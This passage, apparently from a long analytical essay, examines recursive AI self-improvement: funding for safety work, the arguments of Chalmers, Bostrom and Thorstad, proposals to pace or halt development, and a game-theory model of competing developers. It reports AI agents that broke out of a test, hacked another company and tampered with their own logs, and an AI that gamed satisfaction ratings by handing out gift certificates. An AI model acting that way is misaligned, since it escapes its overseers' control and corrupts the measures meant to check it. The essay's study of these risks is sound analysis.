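| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Absent from its listed aims |

With the smaller funders included, the *Bulletin*'s figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Both sums are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the 2026 estimate for Longview doubles its figure for the first half of the year. The list leaves out the Future of Life Institute, governments and the companies' own spending.

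### The money for building it

Far more money is going into making AI improve AI. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built what it calls an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI does not say how much of its budget it spends on this, and a figure would be hard to define because the same models and chips also serve its customers.

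Recursive, a startup founded to build AI that improves itself and led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The venture capital firms GV and Greycroft led the round. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part, Nvidia directly and AMD through an investment arm. The $650 million is more than all the donors in the *Bulletin* gave to AI safety in 2025.

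Its investors don't have to believe in an intelligence explosion, and Socher doesn't seem to believe in one himself. He told an audience in December that self-improvement "is on a spectrum" and still needs computing power, and he mocked the idea of robot factories multiplying without a supply chain. An AI system that did half the work of an expensive research team would be worth a great deal even if progress never accelerated by itself. The investment shows that people with money at stake expect useful automation, which supports the weaker claims about AI research but is little evidence for the stronger ones.

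Socher also thinks the danger is manageable, because his company chooses the rewards its systems learn from and because any business would switch off an AI that worked against it. But he also illustrated how hard it is to choose those rewards, with an AI that was told to raise customer satisfaction using only real customers' ratings and gave out a $1,000 gift certificate for each call to get top marks. Lichtenberg points out that the plan to switch off a misbehaving system assumes someone will still be able to do so.

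Rosenfeld estimates that the five biggest technology companies will spend over $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. That is more than 300 times the *Bulletin*'s forecast of donations to AI safety. Only some of the spending will pay for research, and only some of that research will be done by AI, so the ratio shows how small safety philanthropy is beside the industry but doesn't measure investment in self-improvement.

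### Did the argument divert money from saving lives?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a leading critic of the intelligence-explosion argument, thinks the argument has already done harm through philanthropy. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, he called it one of the most influential arguments that AI threatens human survival. He said such arguments had led effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, to shift "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars" a year from programmes that save a life for $5,000 to high salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford.

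AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a related complaint and cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* attributes the same number to a forum tally of all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given away. The figure therefore covers eight years of grants, including some outside alignment. The funder's own figure for 2024 alone is half that total, which suggests that the two counts use different definitions of AI safety.

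Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, checked the 2024 grants and had the same trouble with categories. After adding money for AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy had filed under another heading, Haimes counted about $136 million for AI safety, compared with about $280 million for global health and wellbeing. Thorstad's "hundreds of millions" fairly describes what all donors together spent on AI safety in 2025, but "billions" would have been too high.

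But the money spent on AI safety might not otherwise have gone to the poor. The best available evidence of what the donors would have done with it is how much they gave to GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective health charities. Open Philanthropy cut its yearly allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million in 2023. This is consistent with Thorstad's argument, but AI safety cannot account for all of the cut, which was much larger than everything the organisation committed to AI safety in 2024. The cut also followed a steep fall in the share price of Facebook's parent company, the source of the Moskovitz fortune.

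In 2026 the allocation reversed direction sharply, rising from $175 million to $1 billion in what Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes as a one-off surge. GiveWell had committed $418 million from all its donors in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Global health charities and AI safety can therefore each expect about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving this year. Coefficient Giving raised the allocation mainly because it expects to have much more money in future, from assets it calls "extremely volatile". *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) plausibly interprets these assets as AI wealth.

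The forecast of transformative AI also helped, in a small way, to direct money to global health, the opposite of what Thorstad describes. Coefficient Giving reasons that if AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that health charities will need donations less later, so it makes sense to spend the money sooner. It considers this a secondary reason for its funding of work such as vaccination and malaria programmes.

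A sounder version of his charge is that money spent on AI safety cannot also buy vaccines, even when both budgets are growing. Berger concedes in his annual letter that "we still face some zero-sum budget decisions", and GiveWell says that needs far exceed the money it expects to raise. If saving a life costs $5,000, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 could have saved about 70,000 people, provided such cheap programmes had room for it. Coefficient Giving credits a little over $1 billion of its past grants with saving more than 100,000 lives, or around $10,000 each, which would lower the estimate to about 35,000. For anyone who thinks the AI grants achieve nothing, that is how many more lives the money could have saved elsewhere.

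Haimes suggested that safety philanthropy might be excused because it is tiny compared with the industry's spending. Thorstad replied that effective altruists care about where the next dollar does most good, so they need strong evidence before moving it from programmes known to work. That seems right, and the funders do not claim to have such evidence. Berger told Smith that the original bet on AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Berger also argues that philanthropy should pay for independent technical expertise because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

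This defence depends on how much is at stake, and would still hold if AI progress were gradual. To show that the grants were a mistake, Thorstad would also have to refute the other arguments for AI risk, some of which he disputes separately. Among the funders whose reasons are published, only Tallinn names self-improvement as the argument that persuaded him, and his fund gives about $30 million a year to AI. The published reasons therefore do not support the claim that this argument diverted hundreds of millions.

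They may understate the prediction's influence, though. Tallinn was a major early donor to MIRI and co-founded two other institutes that work on threats to human survival. By 2015, staff at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, had been talking to MIRI for years. Fear of an intelligence explosion helped build the small field that Open Philanthropy then expanded. Some of that growth would probably have come anyway once chatbots made AI a public concern, and there is no good way to estimate how much.

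Thorstad also complains that people worried about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety" and made it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as military AI or the theft of data by foreign governments. Donors have begun to spread their money more widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for work against concentrated authority and another $2–4 million for using AI to help people with little power. Each sum is at most a fortieth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

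## The case for putting self-improvement first

Few funders give self-improvement as their main reason for paying for AI safety, but some of the best-known people in AI want governments to treat it as an urgent priority. Their case builds on older work in philosophy. I. J. Good asserted that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, and two philosophers later tried to supply the steps he left out.

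### From an assertion to an argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set out his version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as a human, and that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human and then to superintelligence. He described superintelligence as being as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He made each step conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

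Chalmers argued that AI should be able to pass human level because people are likely to build it with a method they can improve. He called such a method extendible. Engineers can usually improve a method that has worked once, whereas parents cannot have a cleverer child by getting better at reproduction. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, a better version should produce something more intelligent.

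The step to superintelligence contains the feedback loop. Suppose a system 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same. After 25 generations, the newest system is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the original makers. This depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He recognised that the thesis might be false. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

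Nobody knows how to measure "10% more intelligent", and Chalmers tried to avoid relying on such a measure. His argument requires only an ability that helps to build systems with more of that ability, as long as other important abilities increase with it. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. But even if all his premises are true, it does not follow that an intelligence explosion would happen within months, because Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human level.

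Nick Bostrom took up the question of speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. He expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, like the imaginary company whose every doubling took 12 months. Each doubling takes less time if recalcitrance falls and more if it rises.

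Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A project might lack a single key insight and leap ahead once it found it. Its owners might already have enough computers to run many copies of the system. A system that had just learned to read well could also quickly absorb whole libraries. He concluded that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. Language models have since absorbed much of the text on the internet without setting off an explosion, so that text is no longer an untapped source of sudden gains for a future system. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is a useful way to organise the question, but researchers need data from AI development to learn how recalcitrance behaves.

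### The case made in 2026

Chan and colleagues have such data, though they call the evidence preliminary. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have first-hand knowledge of the subject and a stake in it.

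They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces still better AI systems. They think AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also understand their own work better than anyone else's and would gain a large commercial advantage by automating it.

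Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skill, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Since a day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

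The estimate assumes that expert-level AI exists and costs no more to run than today's models. It also uses all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for its customers. If expert-level AI cost 100 times as much to run, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers, still far more than any AI company has. A bigger weakness is that the calculation does not address whether so many researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas.

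The automated workforce would then grow as the systems became more efficient. The price of a given level of language-model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If software alone continued to cut costs at those rates, the same chips could run 100 times as many automated researchers after between eight months and a little over two years. The number of human researchers in America took seven decades to grow that much. Some of the past savings came from better chips, so software alone would probably take longer. Chan and colleagues also discuss several obstacles, including diminishing returns and slow training runs, but calculate that progress could still become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

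They expect benefits from this, such as medical cures that arrive years or decades early, but they also see three ways an explosion would add to the risks of AI. One is that society might not adapt in time. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The mismatch is smaller in cybersecurity, where defenders can use fast AI systems too.

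Automation could also weaken human oversight. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with the wrong goals could then corrupt the development of its successor. Chan and colleagues cite as a warning an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to work separately on tests of hacking ability, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI lost control of these agents without an intelligence explosion, so the incident is better evidence that oversight is already weak than that acceleration would weaken it.

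The remaining danger is that one state, company or branch of government could become able to far outthink the others, which could then no longer restrain it. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Within a country, a leader who could replace officials with AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might catch up quickly enough to preserve these restraints, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

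They recommend that governments find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer and constrain automated research, and prepare society for the consequences. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research budget among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Outside inspectors could work at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power plants. To constrain research, governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period or arrange for data centres to pause particular jobs. Preparing society would include emergency plans, better medical defences and AI tools for citizens to detect unlawful uses of AI by their own government.

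### Why start before the evidence is in

Chan and colleagues also argue that preparation is urgent because governments can take years to pass laws, train inspectors and work out how to verify an international agreement, whereas an intelligence explosion might take months. Anyone who waits for proof that it has begun will probably start too late. They therefore want governments to prepare now and activate the measures as evidence comes in.

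Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an intelligence explosion, and that starting to prepare now instead of at the first clear signs would prevent $1 trillion of damage if it happened. It would be worth spending up to $100 billion on early preparation, even though an explosion is unlikely. The figures are invented, but they show that the argument works only if the chance is more than negligible and early work can achieve something that later work could not.

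Work can also start too early to be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good idea of how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models are far better subjects, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His objection applies more to experiments than to legislation, since a government does not need an advanced model to train inspectors.

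The timing argument justifies doing some work early, but self-improvement should come first only if an additional researcher or dollar would achieve more there than on, say, biological weapons or interpretability. Chan and colleagues do not make that comparison. They need it less because several of their proposals, such as outside inspection and better medical defences, would be useful even if AI progress never accelerated.

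### Pacing or stopping

People who share this fear disagree about how to respond. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports on "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

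That modesty helped the letter attract senior signers, including Amodei and Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The signers' reasons varied. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company would leave on its own, and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts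 disagreed this way about its safety.

By September Amodei wanted a slowdown, and wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, but may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to at least January.

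A fixed wait matters more as the loop gets faster. A 60-day wait adds about a sixth to the time if each generation of AI takes a year to build the next, and triples it if each generation takes a month. A company can still continue its research during the wait by using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of takeoff by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, although he proposes the wait alongside other measures.

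Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days, and only if no research happened during them. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field also makes its competitors race faster.

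Anthropic's critics made the charge collectively on 18 November, shortly before the company's stock market listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also objects to Anthropic's lobbying and weakened safety pledges. The signatories include Soares and Geoffrey Irving, whose organisation, Resolution, received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. But Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so a signature does not imply belief in an intelligence explosion.

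Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he urges Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing it and to campaign for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

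Even people who might accept self-improvement under some conditions struggle to agree on those conditions. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an October workshop where he and others tried to list them. One member of the group refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

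Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks the members were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems but do little in the physical world by itself. Others imagined AI that ran its own factories and robots, or AI whose thinking would be as far beyond people as choosing a country to move to is beyond a dog. Good cybersecurity might be enough to prepare for the mildest of these outcomes, but it would do little about AI that nobody could understand. Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one outcome over another, and wants clarity on this before anyone proceeds.

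### A game between two developers

Many people think competition makes it impossible for one developer to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither went ahead. Conitzer wrote down a simple game to check whether this description is right.

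Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage d, which both developers suffer. The damage from two programmes might add up, or either programme alone might cause all of it, so that a second adds nothing.

| Who starts | A's payoff if damage adds up | A's payoff if a second programme adds no damage |
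|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
| Only A | 1 − d | 1 − d |
| Only B | −d | −d |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If damage adds up, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − d whatever B does. At d = 1/4, both developers start and gain. At d = 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only when d is between 1/2 and 1. At d = 3/2, even a purely selfish developer with no competitor would lose by starting. Conitzer reports that most people at the workshop would have put the damage higher still.

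The result at d = 3/2 is different if a second programme adds no damage. If B holds back, A should too, because 0 is better than −1/2. But if B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting and −3/2 by holding back, so A does better by starting. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both enjoy candles, and if either lights one in a flammable house, everything burns. A neighbour who expects the other to light candles anyway gains nothing by not lighting any. He suggests that the neighbours could have formed this habit when the candles were tiny and kept it up when only large ones were on sale, just as AI companies have become used to pushing ahead with each new model.

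The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer wants to break an agreement to hold back, so somebody has to enforce it. In the burning-house game, neither wants to break the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so outside inspectors who could confirm that nobody had started might be enough. Conitzer expects the real situation to be somewhere between the two.

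The case for Häggström's principle of stopping regardless of what others do also differs between the two games. If damage adds up, A's programme does the two developers 2d of damage in total and brings a benefit of 1, so a developer that cared about both developers should stop alone whenever d is above 1/2. If a second programme adds no damage and B is going ahead regardless, A prevents no damage by stopping unless its example changes B's mind. Supporters of stopping alone, whose slogan is "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", hope for something like this.

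Real developers do not each make a single choice at the same moment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another two-player analysis, has the same limitation, but it suggests that in a longer game a country might pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. No single decision starts self-improvement either, since companies already use AI in research and hand over a little more of the work each month. Conitzer points out that people could create a clear decision by agreeing on a red line. Amodei's waiting period is one attempt to draw such a line.

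### When the stakes are enormous

Arguments that multiply a probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a promised reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to pay, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the bargain look worthwhile. Similarly, if human extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of an intelligence explosion could justify spending any sum on safety or giving a government sweeping powers over research.

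The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who agreed could argue that AI companies should go faster because each year of delay would lead to millions of deaths.

People who want to prepare early can answer that they consider an explosion likely enough to plan for, as governments plan for floods and epidemics, and are not relying on a minute probability. They should drop the argument if the chance turned out to be one in a billion. The size of the disaster counts in favour of a measure only to the extent that the measure would make the disaster less likely or less severe, and the measure's drawbacks still count against it. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to weigh the danger of an unchecked explosion against delayed progress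 and the potential for abuse, such as a government slowing down research at every company except a favoured one.

This is a good defence of cheap measures that governments can easily reverse. Reporting rules cost little, and a method of verifying treaties does no harm if nobody needs it. The defence is weaker for a long halt, which would delay the benefits of AI to prevent a disaster that might never have happened. People who want a halt therefore need much stronger evidence of danger than people who want companies to file reports.

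## The case that the prediction carries too much weight

David Thorstad thinks that fear of an intelligence explosion has misdirected charitable giving and that the argument behind it is weak. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, both of which earlier critics denied. He doubts that AI would then improve itself fast enough, for long enough, to produce an explosion.

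### Growth that has to last

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate, through self-improvement, until it causes a break in human history. After the break, people's fate would depend on systems perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as they are. Steady exponential growth is too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* is hyperbolic, which means that growth accelerates until intelligence becomes infinite at a fixed date. In that model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

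Rapid growth often stops early. A well-known model from 1960 fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Because sustained growth at such rates would be so unusual, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the people who predict it. They need many strong reasons, and showing that an explosion is physically possible is not enough. His wording softened between the working paper (Thorstad 2022) and the published version, both titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The working paper called the defenders' growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" until they met the burden. The published version calls the assumptions "undersupported" and recommends "low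 credence".

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find once the easier ones have been found. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects automated researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

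Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt the prediction. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be reduced, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits how much chips can improve, because the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and denser chips are harder to cool.

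Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent.

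### Why he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom fail

Chalmers's proportionality thesis ties design ability to intelligence. As evidence, he says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led Turing to design a computer and the average person to design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement.

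He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid this by talking only about design ability. But then the example works only if Turing's machines were good at designing machines, and it isn't clear that they could design anything.

Bostrom gave more detailed reasons, and Thorstad examines each one. Some of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but give little support for an intelligence explosion. An AI system might well improve by reading the Library of Congress, but humanity already has the library and has not become superintelligent. Thorstad thinks other scenarios, such as a single missing insight that completes the system, restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

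His most telling criticism concerns the step that produces infinite growth. Bostrom's formula divides effort by difficulty. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I*, the result depends on what happens to difficulty:

| How difficulty changes as *I* rises | Speed of improvement | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*² | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity |
| Stays constant | *I* | Exponential |
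| Rises in proportion to *I* | *I* ÷ *I* = 1 | A straight line |

Bostrom supported the top row by assuming that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort behind better chips grew eighteenfold, and that twice the capacity does not mean twice the intelligence. With these corrections, the history suggests that further improvement gets harder.

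### What would follow for extinction and the far future

In the best-known argument that AI threatens human survival, Bostrom and Yudkowsky start with a sudden rise to superintelligence, then add that a superintelligent system could have almost any goal and would seek power to achieve it. Thorstad writes that without the sudden rise, anyone who fears extinction has more to prove. They must show that one AI system could dominate the world even though rivals and governments had time to react, and that ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could end humanity when even using every nuclear weapon probably would not. They must also explain why safety work can't wait for a later generation that understands the technology better.

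It is easier to argue for starting safety research now than it was when Thorstad wrote in 2024. He could reasonably worry then that research on current systems would be irrelevant to future ones, just as research on the logic-based programs of the 1980s is irrelevant to today's neural networks. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company, so researchers can now study at least some of the dangerous behaviour directly. The claim that such behaviour would lead to the end of humanity still needs an argument.

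Thorstad draws a further conclusion about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. He explains in his Into AI Safety interview that many longtermists believe humanity is living through a "time of perils". They put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at 10% or 20%, but expect the risk per century to fall by a factor of at least 10,000 if humanity survives this period. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. If the risk fell ten-thousandfold after this century, removing this century's risk would add about 10,000 centuries.

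The most popular reason for expecting such a fall is that superintelligent AI would protect people from all other dangers, and Thorstad thinks that only a singularity could produce AI so powerful. *Summary*, a forum post that condenses the working paper, adds that people who doubt the singularity will usually see less danger in this century. Both points weaken the case for putting the far future first. They matter less to someone who wants to prevent a disaster for the sake of people already alive.

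### An explosion that stops is still an explosion

Readers of the forum post asked Thorstad why the growth had to be sustained. He replied that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. A reader answered that the break in history comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents on Earth, regardless of how growth proceeds afterwards.

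The reader's answer is the better one for anyone deciding on precautions. Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion also requires only a burst of rapid progress. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck allows such a burst, because research that ran ten times faster would fit ten years of progress into one.

As another reader pointed out, diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration either, if the research workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the paper by Davidson and Eth, concludes that this is probably the case for AI software. Thorstad's own figures for chips are also consistent with acceleration. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, with a doubling every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Progress at the imaginary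 company speeds up as long as that increase is below 100%. The comparison is not conclusive, because AI software may be a much harder field than chips, as drug discovery seems to be. But it shows that a long record of diminishing returns is not evidence of a slowdown until someone measures how steep they are.

The argument that intelligence lags behind computing power depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and one now exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every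 seven months since 2019. Developers were also using exponentially more computing power in those years, so the measure does not show that AI could keep up the pace alone.

The physical limits he describes apply mostly to hardware, while the current debate is about better software on a fixed stock of chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how close they are.

Thorstad replies in the interview that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, with no accelerating growth and no intelligence far beyond the human level, and pretend that nobody ever claimed more. He is right that a weaker claim needs its own argument and doesn't support the dramatic conclusions of the stronger one. But Chan and colleagues do give such an argument, and it doesn't rely on Turing or infinite growth. Thorstad acknowledges that others have built models that reach the opposite conclusion to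 his, though he would like to see more of this work in peer-reviewed journals. He also says that the hypothesis was already losing popularity when he began writing, so his paper succeeds mainly against a version that few people now rely on.

### Evidence he did not have

AI did very little AI research when Thorstad published his working paper in November 2022, but it now does more. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would previously have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with "substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check the figure.

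Even a rough estimate of this kind weakens the argument from the burden of proof. The claim that AI can speed up AI progress is no longer extraordinary. But one fast year at one company is a single point on a curve, and Thorstad made the same objection to Chalmers's use of Turing. The year's progress also relied on human researchers and a growing supply of chips. Nobody has yet observed acceleration that would continue without them, and Thorstad doubted that part of the hypothesis most.

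### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection, which would hold even if AI kept improving very quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A better AI model doesn't help a hospital until a company turns it into a product, doctors learn to use it and the hospital changes its procedures. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

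Access to AI can therefore spread much faster than its effects. Narayanan told a World Bank conference in 2025 that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI added them.

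They conclude that society has many chances to shape what AI does, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. They prefer building resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks, to taking drastic measures against superintelligence. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, such measures would make its real problems, such as inequality, much worse.

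The original essay barely mentions self-improvement. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because a system can't overcome limits in the outside world by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

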